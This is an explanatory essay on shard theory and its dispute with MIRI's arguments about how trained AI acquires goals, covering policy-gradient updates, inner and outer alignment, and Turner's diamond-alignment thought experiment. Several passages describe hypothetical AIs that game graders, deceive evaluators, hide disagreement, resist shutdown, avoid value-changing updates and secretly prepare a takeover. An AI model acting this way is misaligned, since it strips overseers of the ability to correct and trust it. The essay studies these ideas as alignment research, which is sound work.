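# Shard theory and its challenge to MIRI's arguments about AI goals

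## Two accounts of how a trained AI comes to have goals

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system, whether a person or an AI, comes to have values. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Quintin Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Their central claim is that training gives a learner many values, each active only in some situations, rather than a single goal that it maximizes. That put them at odds with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had long argued that a sufficiently capable AI will very probably pursue something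 its makers never intended and kill everyone as a result. Pope and Turner came to think that several of the arguments for this conclusion depend on mistaken assumptions about what training does to a network.

### What training does

A neural network is a very large formula. It takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute an output, such as a prediction or a choice of action. Training starts from random weights. The network produces an output, a program scores it, and an algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The gradient lists those directions and how much each weight affects the score. In supervised learning, the score is a loss, a measure of error that training is meant to lower. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the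 word that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that is high when an action turned out well by the designer's standard. Chatbot developers train a model on text prediction first and then use reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions. Policy gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust a policy's weights after each action. Stripped to its essentials, the update is:

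change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log probability of the action taken

The learning rate is a constant that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction in which moving the weights would make the action just taken more likely.

Suppose that a baby's whole policy has one weight, w. A feature x equals 1 when juice is visible and 0 when it isn't, and the probability of reaching out is sigmoid(wx), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With w = 0 the baby reaches half the time, whatever it sees. For the action "reach", the gradient of the log probability works out to x × (1 − sigmoid(wx)). Now juice is visible, the baby happens to reach, and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 1, the change in w is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Repeating the episode gives this:

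| Rewarded reaches so far | w | Chance of reaching, juice visible | Chance of reaching, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The last column doesn't change, because x is 0 there and the weight has no effect. The baby has acquired a tendency that switches on when the baby sees juice.

Reward appears in the update but not in the policy. A first reward of 2 would have made w 1 and the probability 0.73, and a reward of −1 would have made them −0.5 and 0.38. But the formula for the baby's next choice contains only w and x, so if the rewards and updates stopped, the baby would keep reaching for juice as before.

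On average, the rule also moves w toward higher reward. At w = 0 with juice in view, the baby reaches with probability 0.5, and w then increases by 0.5; otherwise there is no reward and w doesn't change. The average step is 0.25, which is exactly the slope of expected reward at that point. So it's fair to describe training as a search for policies that score well, but this doesn't imply that the final policy contains any representation of the score.

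The toy case leaves out nearly everything that makes the question hard. The feature x was given, whereas a real network has to learn its features. The episode has only one step, so it is clear which action earned the reward. The policy does not predict or plan, and it has only one feature that could be reinforced. Suppose the policy also had a feature y, equal to 1 whenever the baby expects a reward, with its own weight v. If juice is in view and the baby also expects a reward, both weights go from 0 to 0.5. This update is the same whether the baby is coming to want juice or coming to want reward. Experiments have to determine which of the two a trained network ends up wanting.

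### MIRI's account

MIRI's researchers start from the finished agent and work backward. An expected utility maximizer gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action a with the highest probability-weighted total:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that we should expect an AI to behave like this even if nobody programs it to, because an agent that doesn't will defeat its own aims. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a penny each time to trade a slice for one they prefer. After three trades, they have the same kind of slice they started with and three fewer pennies.

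*There are no coherence theorems* lays out the general argument before attacking it. Certain theorems supposedly show that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function is liable to follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. Sufficiently advanced AIs won't follow such strategies, so their choices will fit a utility function. The essay objects that no theorem shows what the first step claims. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales gives a qualified version of the conclusion, that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad abilities at a high level, would act *as if* maximizing expected utility. This claim is only about choices, so it could be true of a machine with no utility function written inside it, and it leaves open what the machine would want.

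Yudkowsky took up that second matter in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of "lethalities" from 2022 that is still the most compact statement of the position. One premise is orthogonality, the idea that intelligence can in principle serve almost any compact goal, so a clever AI isn't automatically kind. Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources, improve themselves and hide their disagreement with their programmers until they are nearly sure of winning. The stock example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It has no malice toward people, but it could make more paperclips by using their atoms than by letting them live. Shutdown is also a threat to such an agent, because it can't pursue its goal once it no longer exists. MIRI tried and failed to specify a coherent agent that would let itself be shut down without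 also trying to cause the shutdown. If all this is right, most of the goals an AI might have are disastrous once it is powerful enough, and somebody has to give it one of the few that aren't.

Yudkowsky argues that optimizing a network very hard on an exact loss function doesn't give the network that loss function as a goal that it will keep pursuing in new circumstances. His evidence is human evolution, an analogy that Pope rejects. Yudkowsky adds that no one has a general method for putting a chosen property inside a network or for checking that it's there. The loss depends on the network's outputs, and a system with quite different goals could deliberately produce the same outputs.

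Successfully installing the objective would not solve the problem either. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a model that learned perfectly what they reward would also learn their mistakes. A strong enough agent that cared about the reward signal itself could take control of whatever produces it.

The deepest point on the list is an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a bad goal that produces good behavior on every training example. Yudkowsky concludes that once a system's abilities start to carry over to situations far from training, they will carry further than its good behavior does. The baby with two weights is a small example. As long as juice and expected reward always occur together, no update separates w from v, and the difference shows only when one occurs without the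 other. For an AGI, the difference might show only when it first becomes able to overpower its makers, which is why Yudkowsky insists that developers must succeed on the "first critical try". His standard of success is low, since he would settle for an AGI that carries out one enormously powerful task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people.

Yudkowsky and the shard theorists agree that training does not simply copy its objective into the network, and neither side predicts that AIs will maximize their reward. Some of the heat in the later exchanges comes from forgetting this agreement. They disagree about what ends up in the network instead. Yudkowsky expects whatever goal happened to fit, which would be an accident from the developers' point of view. Pope and Turner expect a set of values that depends on the history of rewards in a regular way that researchers can study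 and then use.

### How shards form

Pope and Turner start with a learner that begins with almost nothing and work forward. Daniel Filan, introducing Pope on his podcast AXRP in 2023, described shard theory as being about what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out locally random and have to learn their contents, and that the brain continually learns to predict its own sensory input. It also assumes that the brain has an innate reward system, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before a reward, making them more likely in similar situations.

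Shard theory's running example is a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby is born with a crude circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. The circuit can't respond to juice itself, because the baby has no concept of juice yet and the genes could not have specified where in the brain that concept would later form. The baby flails about and gets some juice into its mouth. The circuit fires, and a process of credit assignment strengthens the neural activity that led up to this.

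How it picks out that activity is uncertain. In *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the program, David Udell guesses that it strengthens whatever was running during the last thirty seconds, except what was already running just before. This rule is simple enough for an old part of the brain to carry out, but it is imprecise, because it strengthens both the grab that got the juice and every twitch that accompanied it. Twitches don't reliably lead to juice, so later rewards don't keep strengthening them, but grabbing a pouch within reach keeps working. The lasting result is a heuristic with a trigger, much like the one-weight policy above.

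Meanwhile the brain's predictive learning builds a model of the world that includes objects, rooms and people, and new heuristics attach to the new concepts. The baby learns to turn toward a juice pouch at the edge of its vision, then to crawl to one across the room. Each new routine is reinforced because it leads to a situation where an older routine already works. Eventually the child looks where juice is likely to be, even with no pouch in sight. By now the heuristics form what Pope and Turner call a juice shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts, and they take a person's values to be influences of this kind. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a social example. Someone sees a friend smile, which is rewarding, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke,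 which produces a friendship shard.

A world model also makes planning possible. The child can imagine a course of action and its result before moving, so the juice shard can now affect which plan the child chooses. The thought of juice activates the shard, which then pushes toward plans that the child's model predicts will end with juice. Pope and Turner call this bidding, a metaphor for a mechanical process. Rewards strengthened this kind of activity because it made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. The child's plans aim at juice as the child conceives of it, and the sugar circuit that started the process need not be part of those plans.

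Most situations activate several shards, whose combined influence produces a plan. Udell describes this as negotiation. For example, someone who dislikes their egotistical streak turns down a top law school because going there would feed it, even though the pay from a prestigious legal career would serve their other goals. Similarly, people who know that heroin would be intensely rewarding avoid it because it would make them neglect everything they now care about. Udell thinks such choices are mysterious if a person has one fixed utility function. That seems overstated, since a maximizer that foresaw a change in its own goals would also try to prevent it. Shard theory better explains someone who carefully avoids bars for weeks, then walks past one and goes on a binge. In that case, the context seems to determine which value controls the person's behavior.

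Udell treats shards as compatible with utility functions. A ranking of all possible worlds is far too big to fit in a brain, and on Udell's view shards are what such a ranking looks like after compression into a few manageable terms. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the whole agent would act roughly like a maximizer of some blend of them. A shard theorist can therefore accept that capable agents tend toward coherence and still expect the final blend to include many things. Udell argues that if training gives an AI some shards that care about people, even among many strange ones, those shards will bargain for a share of the outcome, and even a small share of what a superhuman AI could achieve would be a great deal. Alignment can therefore partly succeed on Udell's account, which is almost impossible on Yudkowsky's.

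Udell writes that shard theory is "probably not going to pan out", as most new research programs don't. Udell also notes that the theory doesn't fit the way adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes years after the event and with no new punishment or reward. A crude innate circuit has no access to that kind of understanding, so it's unclear how greater wisdom could change which shards grow stronger.

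### Does the theory fit people?

The main objection to shard theory as an account of human values came from behavior genetics, within weeks of the main essay. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins and 17,804 traits, found an average heritability of 0.49. The figure for political values is about 0.4, and researchers have found some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions and tastes in food. Growing up in the same household usually makes surprisingly little difference. Heritability also tends to rise with age, most famously for intelligence, from around 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. The critics suggested that it should instead fall if genes supply a few crude reward circuits at birth and experience does the rest.

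Pope replied that he had never disputed the heritability figures; his own rough guess was that genes explain half the variation in a typical trait, values included. The theory limits only how genes can have this influence. They can't write "be conservative" or "fear death" into a brain whose concepts don't exist yet, but they can make one person's reward circuits differ from another's, and they can alter how the brain learns. Breeders have tamed foxes by selection, which Pope took as a sign that innate reward circuits vary between individuals. Those circuits also keep acting throughout life, so genetic influence should grow with age, just as an artificial agent behaves randomly at the start of training and comes to reflect its reward function more and more. Turner added that mathematical skill is heritable, although evolution can hardly have hard-coded it.

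Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, offered a further explanation for the weak effect of upbringing. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argued that people keep learning as adults, in surroundings their parents don't control, and settle into whatever suits their own innate reward function. Even in childhood, parents are at a disadvantage. They can praise a child a few times a day, perhaps for the wrong thing, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts gets a perfectly targeted reward for each one, possibly thousands of times a day.

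The reply succeeds. A heritability estimate carries no information about how genes lead to values, so it can't refute a theory of that process, and it can't do much to support one either. Pope conceded that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. The estimates are also disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* relays an argument from Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, that twin models count interactions between genes and a shared home environment as purely genetic. Turner acknowledged that he would put less weight on the rest of the analysis if brains turned out not to learn mostly from scratch. The issue is less pressing for artificial networks, since developers choose the reward function and the starting weights. The genetic evidence could weaken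 the case for using people as a guide to AI, but it doesn't affect the update rule.

A later objection concerns top-down influences on learning. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with what psychologists know about conditioning, the learning of responses through reward and association, and finds a good match as far as it goes. But people also decide what to pay attention to, and they make conscious plans, such as a diet, that can stop them when they are already reaching for the juice. Most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably come from imitation and from what others tell them, not from rewards of their own. These processes connect experiences that, according to shard theory, would stay in separate contexts. The essay doesn't claim that conscious plans usually win, and the difficulty of dieting suggests that in this respect people behave somewhat as shard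 theory describes.

In the discussion of *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a commenter with 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience thought shard theory was quite right about how today's reinforcement learning networks learn, but wrong about people. The commenter said that people choose explicit goals through a separate process and can work out what their rewards have in common. In the commenter's view, an AGI would need explicit goals too, and with a good enough internal predictor of reward, it might identify reward as the thing its training had favored and make that its goal.

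## Turner's argument against dividing alignment into outer and inner problems

An AI that made reward its goal would be safe only if the reward measured what its makers wanted. Much alignment research has therefore aimed to find a measure that is safe to pursue, then build an AI that pursues it. Turner argues that either step may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

### The two gaps

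*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper that MIRI supported, named the two problems. It calls a system an "optimizer" only if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. The training algorithm is one, because it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces might be another, if it makes plans of its own. There would then be two objectives, one that training uses to score the network and one that the network uses to choose its plans. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match the programmers' intentions, and the inner alignment problem is to make the network's objective match the training objective.

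Suppose every door in a training maze is red, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will both score perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate just as skillfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

In 2021 Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, restated the definitions. He defined outer alignment as the problem of finding a loss or reward function such that a model that optimized it would be desirable, and inner alignment as the problem of training a model that does optimize it.

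In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) argues against a strategy he drew from an AXRP interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The strategy is to write an objective that captures what we want, train the AI on that objective, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Christiano had described a plan like this as one possibility, and he doubted that a real system's problems divide so neatly. Turner doesn't claim this is Christiano's favorite plan, but he sees many or all of its parts in most alignment proposals.

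### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

Suppose a company wants an AI to make diamonds, and the company scores each plan by how many diamonds a very smart person expects it to produce. One plan would make a thousand diamonds, and the person correctly expects a thousand. Another would make none, but it looks so convincing that the person expects a million. An agent that cares about the score will pick the second plan, but an agent that cares about diamonds won't, provided it can see that the plan produces none.

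So if the company fully succeeds at inner alignment, it gets an agent that searches for errors in the grader. To be safe, the company would need what Turner calls robust grading, an objective that still scores plans correctly when a very capable agent is searching for its mistakes. Turner is 95% confident that real objectives will always have such mistakes, because the number of possible plans is astronomical and real-world judgments aren't clear-cut. He compares the scheme to building a superintelligent sociopath that only wants to make toasters, and arranging the world so that it can get toasters only by making diamonds.

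Turner also notes that researchers have failed to write down a safe objective for human values, for making diamonds, and even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. These goals differ enormously in complexity, so he suspects the difficulty comes from the grading itself.

The argument works against an agent whose goal is the grader's output, but "the objective" can also mean the outcome being graded. In the maze example, the objective is to reach a door, and an inner-aligned agent would care about doors. A simulated maze hides the difference between reaching the door and being graded as reaching it, because the program can read the agent's position exactly. In the physical world, somebody has to judge from a camera or a report, so an agent can appear to reach the door without reaching it. A defender of the distinction between outer and inner alignment can reply that the intended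 goal was always to reach the door.

An agent that cares about diamonds can still make mistakes. It has to predict which plan leads to diamonds, and when it compares millions of plans, the one it predicts will produce the most diamonds is likely to be one that it overrates. In an earlier essay, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner accepts that this might happen a little. But he argues that someone who values time with friends doesn't look for a plan that would trick them into thinking they were with friends, because they can see that the plan wouldn't lead to time with friends. An agent that cares about diamonds likewise has no motive to deceive itself, though it can still overrate a plan by mistake.

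### Loss as a shaping tool

The middle step of the strategy assumes that developers should train on the objective they want the AI to pursue. In a policy gradient update, though, reward only scales a change to the weights. Turner compares loss and reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treats reliably lead to a dog that stands.

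Machine learning already uses stand-ins of this kind. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a program that sorts items into two classes. People care about how many mistakes it makes, but a tiny change to one weight usually leaves that number unchanged, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Developers instead train the program on the hinge loss, a related quantity that does change. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) studied classifiers trained with a loss that weights each kind of mistake by how bad it is for people, and found that a loss that matches human objectives in theory is not always the best one for training. Sorting items is very different from wanting diamonds, but these examples support Turner's general point that the right training signal can differ from the right goal.

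Turner concludes that developers should focus on the early and middle stages of training, when the AI's values are forming and people can still supervise it. A superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, so the score it gets for a factory design late in training hardly matters.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the idea that training produces high-scoring networks to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner agrees that the simpler view is sometimes good enough. For example, developers can train a chess program by simply rewarding it for winning, because a computer can check a win exactly.

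The chisel view describes the problem of aligning anything like an AGI but doesn't solve it. Nobody yet knows which sequence of rewards produces which values, and developers control a reward function far better than they control what a network learns from it. Turner replies that a network that cared only about its training objective would also need a very particular internal structure, and that he has never seen a detailed description of one. That seems right, and it means the traditional strategy faces the same lack of knowledge that makes his own approach difficult.

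### What people's values are evidence for

Turner's third argument compares people with the reward systems in their own brains, rather than with evolution, a better-known comparison that he considers loose. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to set off his reward circuitry. Past rewards helped to form his loyalty to his friends, which now motivates him on its own. In the language of the 2019 paper, human values are inner alignment failures. They are the only human-compatible values that have ever existed, so anyone who insists on inner alignment rules out the only process known to produce them. Pope concluded that researchers should learn to cause the right inner alignment failure on purpose.

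Human reward isn't safe to optimize. Turner cites a 1986 medical report about a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic, and for two years she neglected her family and her hygiene to spend whole days on it. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

Turner estimates how much the human case should count. One hypothesis is that inner alignment is a good and feasible way to give an AI human-compatible values; the other is that inner alignment failures are the way to do it. He guesses that the facts about people are worth "around a bit or so" against the outer/inner approach. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1:

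P(what we see in people | failures are the way) / P(what we see in people | inner alignment is the way) = 2

Updating multiplies the odds by 2. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely would now give failures a 67% probability. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, and would still favor inner alignment.

The evidence may be weaker than Turner suggests. People share one basic brain design, so the billions of repetitions he cites are closer to a single observation. People would also have found their values human-compatible whatever process had formed them. The woman with the electrode is a problem for Turner too. Her love for her family was presumably an ordinary learned value, but it didn't protect her once she had a button that delivered reward directly. Still, Turner claimed only a modest update, which is reasonable.

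### What is left of the distinction

Hubinger had already conceded much of this. Turner quotes him as saying that "our biggest mistake" was using terminology that presumes one way to build an aligned model, which is to find an aligned loss function and then train a model to optimize it. Hubinger kept using the terms for plans that do work that way.

Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition in private. Under this definition, if the reward function rewards gold coins, the aim is a model that cares about gold coins. Turner illustrated it with an imaginary dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a fair picture of his view. In the example, a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it solves a maze and touches the coin at the end. The AI could fool this person by replacing the window with a fake display, but if it has come to want gold coins, it has no reason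 to. Turner found this version largely compatible with shard theory. The dialogue's Hubinger warns that in practice developers will probably need many more rewards to rule out an AI that also goes for silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training.

A commenter on Turner's essay made a similar point. Training keeps taking the agent into situations its makers didn't plan for, and somebody has to score those correctly too. If the evaluators accidentally reward the agent for cubic zirconium, or miss a diamond it has hidden from them, the updates will push its values in the wrong direction. Turner first doubted that this was a problem, then answered that even if it is, carefully scoring the situations that actually come up, until the AI can steer its own training, is far easier than finding a guarantee that covers every conceivable plan. He is right, but careful scoring is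 still a demanding requirement, because an agent that has learned to hide a diamond is already producing situations that are hard to score.

Researchers still use the distinction, though often with altered meanings. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) defines outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as that of ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways. Neither definition requires a model that optimizes its loss, so Turner's main complaint doesn't apply to them. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) keeps the older sense of inner alignment, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the 2019 account to explain how a model could pass its tests while pursuing something else. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) lists outer and inner as one scheme among several, but prefers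 to separate work on models' behavior from work on their internal representations. *Alignment via Generalization* defines the alignment problem as a single gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning.

### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner wrote *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* in reply to a remark that he was more specific about what was wrong with the old approach than about what should replace it. It describes how developers might train an AI that makes many diamonds, a goal he chose because it avoids the complexity of human values. Turner counts the outcome as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it really wants diamonds. He made up most of the details and didn't think that AGI would arrive this way.

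The developers begin with a large network that learns to predict images, text and other data, which should give it a concept of a diamond much like ours. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them.

The developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the AI for approaching a diamond. The simplest change to the network that explains the reward is probably something like "if there is a diamond, go to it". To keep the AI from learning to like shiny things in general, the developers replace the diamond with other objects, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white stone, and penalize the AI for approaching them. The two-weight policy from the juice example shows how this could work. Suppose it has one weight for "diamond" and one for "shiny", both starting at 0, and approaches whatever it sees. A reward of 1 for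 approaching a diamond raises both weights to 0.5. A penalty of 1 for approaching the white stone then lowers "shiny" to 0.12 and doesn't change "diamond". After another round, the weights are 0.85 for "diamond" and 0.09 for "shiny".

Turner wants the diamond shard to form early, while the AI knows nothing about its training and so can't fake its preferences. Nobody has to define a diamond by its purity or molecular structure, because the shard attaches to the concept of a diamond the network already has.

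The mazes and chess games then get harder, with a diamond at the end of each. Various shards form, including ones for winning games and for power, and weak ones for human approval and for reward itself. The diamond shard grows most because diamonds are present at every reward. The developers also use gambles to teach the AI to prefer more diamonds. They penalize it for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average.

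Eventually the AI understands its own training and is secretly preparing to take over the world. It notices that further updates could make it care less about diamonds, predicts that it would then make fewer of them, and so avoids those updates. Unlike people, it can test a change on a copy of itself and return to a backup if the change goes badly.

After the takeover, the conflicts between the AI's shards are resolved through compromise. Suppose one shard pushes the AI to look at a nearby diamond, while another pushes it to collect a hundred distant ones before the chance disappears. The AI can do both if it collects the hundred first, so both shards favor a policy of acting in that order. Enough compromises of this kind turn the shards into a stable utility function in which diamonds matter most.

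### Soares's objections and the missing steps

Nate Soares doubted almost every stage. He thought that training focused on diamonds would produce a dumb robot, and that environments hard enough to make it intelligent would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. Turner replied that his curriculum does require thinking, and that he didn't mind if the AI valued understanding as well.

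Soares also expected the AI to pick up goals that resemble the intended one, such as valuing glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner called this one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple interventions could deal with it, and he asked why such goals should replace the diamond shard when they could exist beside it. The swapped objects are only a partial answer, because they separate diamonds only from the alternatives that the developers think of. Some alternatives are also very hard to separate because they fit every training example, such as "whatever my trainers reward". Turner is counting on the AI to learn about diamonds before it has a concept of what its trainers reward.

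Reflection is the more serious problem. Soares pointed out that people's values often conflict, and that the outcome depends on how they resolve the conflict. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet may decide to stop after thinking it over. Similarly, a diamond shard that controls the AI's behavior throughout training might not survive once the AI starts to examine itself. Turner answered that the AI would reject any plan to stop valuing diamonds, because the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. He argued that people give up the mockery because it directly opposes their other strong values, whereas making diamonds only competes with the AI's other values for resources, which leaves room for compromise.

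This reply assumes that the diamond shard controls the AI's decision about what to become. A commenter suggested that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or to seek power, would have the advantage in that decision, and that the others would seem more like a craving for ice cream, something to plan around. Turner acknowledged that the question needs much more serious work, perhaps a mathematical theory of coalitions among values, and Soares's objection stands until there is such a theory.

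Soares also complained that this wasn't the problem MIRI had posed. MIRI had asked how to build an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, hoping to learn how to aim a mind at a target. Turner agreed that he wasn't trying to build a pure diamond maximizer, which he considers extremely hard and unnatural. He had already written in the original essay that an AI that makes a lot of diamonds among other things would count as a success. Soares's point therefore doesn't damage the plan, but it does mean that Turner hadn't solved MIRI's problem.

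*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) considers what happens when the target is human values. It was first titled "Shard theory alignment requires magic", where "magic" means the steps that nobody knows how to do. One such step is choosing the curriculum. If the environments are too simple, the AI can succeed without any concept of people, and if they get hard too quickly, it may learn shortcuts. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess only against a top engine, and is rewarded for each captured piece, will learn to grab pieces and lose. The developers also have to decide whom the AI should be kind to, over what timescale, and how to score ethical dilemmas. Nobody knows when the AI should reflect, either. If it reflects too early, it will lock in crude goals, and if it reflects too late, it may already have learned to exploit errors in its reward.

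Turner objected to the title and noted that he had listed many of these uncertainties himself. He added that value formation might be robust, in which case the obvious methods would work even though nobody could prove it in advance. The essay's author asked how anyone would find that out, since a process can be robust to some choices and not to others, and developers don't know which choices matter. Turner had no method for finding this out, or for the timing of reflection.

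A commenter on the diamond essay questioned whether early training has such lasting effects, which experiments could settle. They argued that each update to a very large network is small and may strengthen every tendency that would have helped, in which case an early diamond shard gets no special advantage. The commenter also found it too good to be true that gradient descent would have exactly the quirks that alignment needs. Turner replied that this doesn't make it false, and that an AI's early habits determine which experiences it later learns from.

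Diamonds are also a forgiving target, because an AI that spends half its resources on games and power still makes a vast number of them. Turner expects a story about human values to be harder to tell, but not fundamentally harder. He shares Udell's hope that an AI could protect people even if only some of its shards cared about them, but he thinks that caring below some threshold would have no effect. He compares such weak caring to a fear of spiders that a person decides to get rid of through therapy.

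## Pope's objections to Yudkowsky and the dispute over what counts as evidence

Turner's plan for diamonds assumes that trainers can find out which rewards produce which values. Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent gives them almost no control over those values. He made this case to a wide audience on the podcast Bankless in early 2023, arguing that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. That March, Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) answered the interview passage by passage. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. He argued only that Yudkowsky's reasons for giving up on existing safety methods were mostly bad, and didn't offer a new one.

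### Evolution and ice cream

Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. People don't make this their goal. They use condoms, and they crave ice cream, which didn't exist when their taste for sugar and fat evolved. Yudkowsky considers human evolution the only known case of an optimizer producing general intelligence, and he points out that humans didn't end up wanting what it selected for.

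Pope replies that selection and gradient descent change different things. He divides every learning system into three levels:

| What the level does | In people | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connectome, the connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activations | Activations |

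Natural selection acts on the genome. It can change a baby's reward circuits, but it can't edit what an adult has learned, and each child has to learn nearly everything again. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights, which store what a network has learned. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so no reward could have made them value it. Pope compares evolution's influence on human values to steering a plane to an airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

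The usual analogy treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope instead sees two separate training runs, since no one alive today learned what to eat on the savanna. In the first, people grew up among gazelles and honey, found them rewarding and came to like them. In the second, people with much the same genome grew up with ice cream, which set off their circuits for sugar and fat, so they came to seek it just as the baby came to seek juice. It's unsurprising that learners with different experiences acquired different tastes, and this is poor evidence about how one trained network will behave when its inputs change. Pope's lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

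A commenter pointed out that the ice cream example is factually wrong. People's ancestors had honey and animal fat, and equal parts of the two would be about 41% sugar and 50% fat, compared with roughly 20% and 10% for ice cream. Yudkowsky conceded this but thought it made the analogy more meaningful, because people's favorite turned out to depend on odd details, such as being cold, that hardly anyone could have predicted. Pope's account answers only part of this. Someone who watches a child enjoy ice cream can predict the craving, while someone who knows only why the reward circuits evolved can't. Developers are more like the person watching the child, but with a large model they can't watch every episode or see exactly what each reward strengthened.

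Other people have revised the analogy. One commenter compared a language model's whole training to evolution and a single conversation to a lifetime, so that the weights set up whatever the model learns from its prompt. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding instead. Unlike natural selection, a breeder can notice that an animal is turning out badly and change the criteria, although both have to work through the genome.

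Pope accepts MIRI's weaker claim, that optimizing for X need not produce a mind that wants X. In his example, language models predict text without wanting to predict it, just as water runs downhill without wanting to dig a deeper lake. MIRI can establish this claim without evidence from evolution, but it needs evidence about gradient descent to support a stronger one, that whatever an AI comes to want will be unpredictable and almost certainly bad. Pope's criticism removes much of the support for that stronger claim.

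Yudkowsky and Soares have since tried to supply such an argument. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that gradient descent sets every weight while selection shapes only a genome, but they conclude that this makes AIs *less* likely to have humanlike values. They argue that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so the simpler way to get creatures that look like good friends was through genes that make them real friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of friendly conversational patterns, so it can work without that shortcut.

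This argument assumes that genes build friendship fairly directly. If shard theory is right about people, friendship instead forms in the connectome. The connectome holds far more information than the genome, and rewards also adjust it directly. A brain has enough room to learn fake friendship, yet most people learn real friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that learning real friendship required human reward circuits, which nobody knows how to copy.

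### Did evolution foreshadow a sudden jump?

Soares uses "sharp left turn" for a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that breaks the methods keeping it aligned. Human history looks like a precedent, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. In a second essay from 2023, Pope argued that this jump had a cause specific to evolution. Once people had culture, they could pass on what they had learned instead of losing most of it at death. AI developers already carry learning forward, so in Pope's view AI can't go through the same change.

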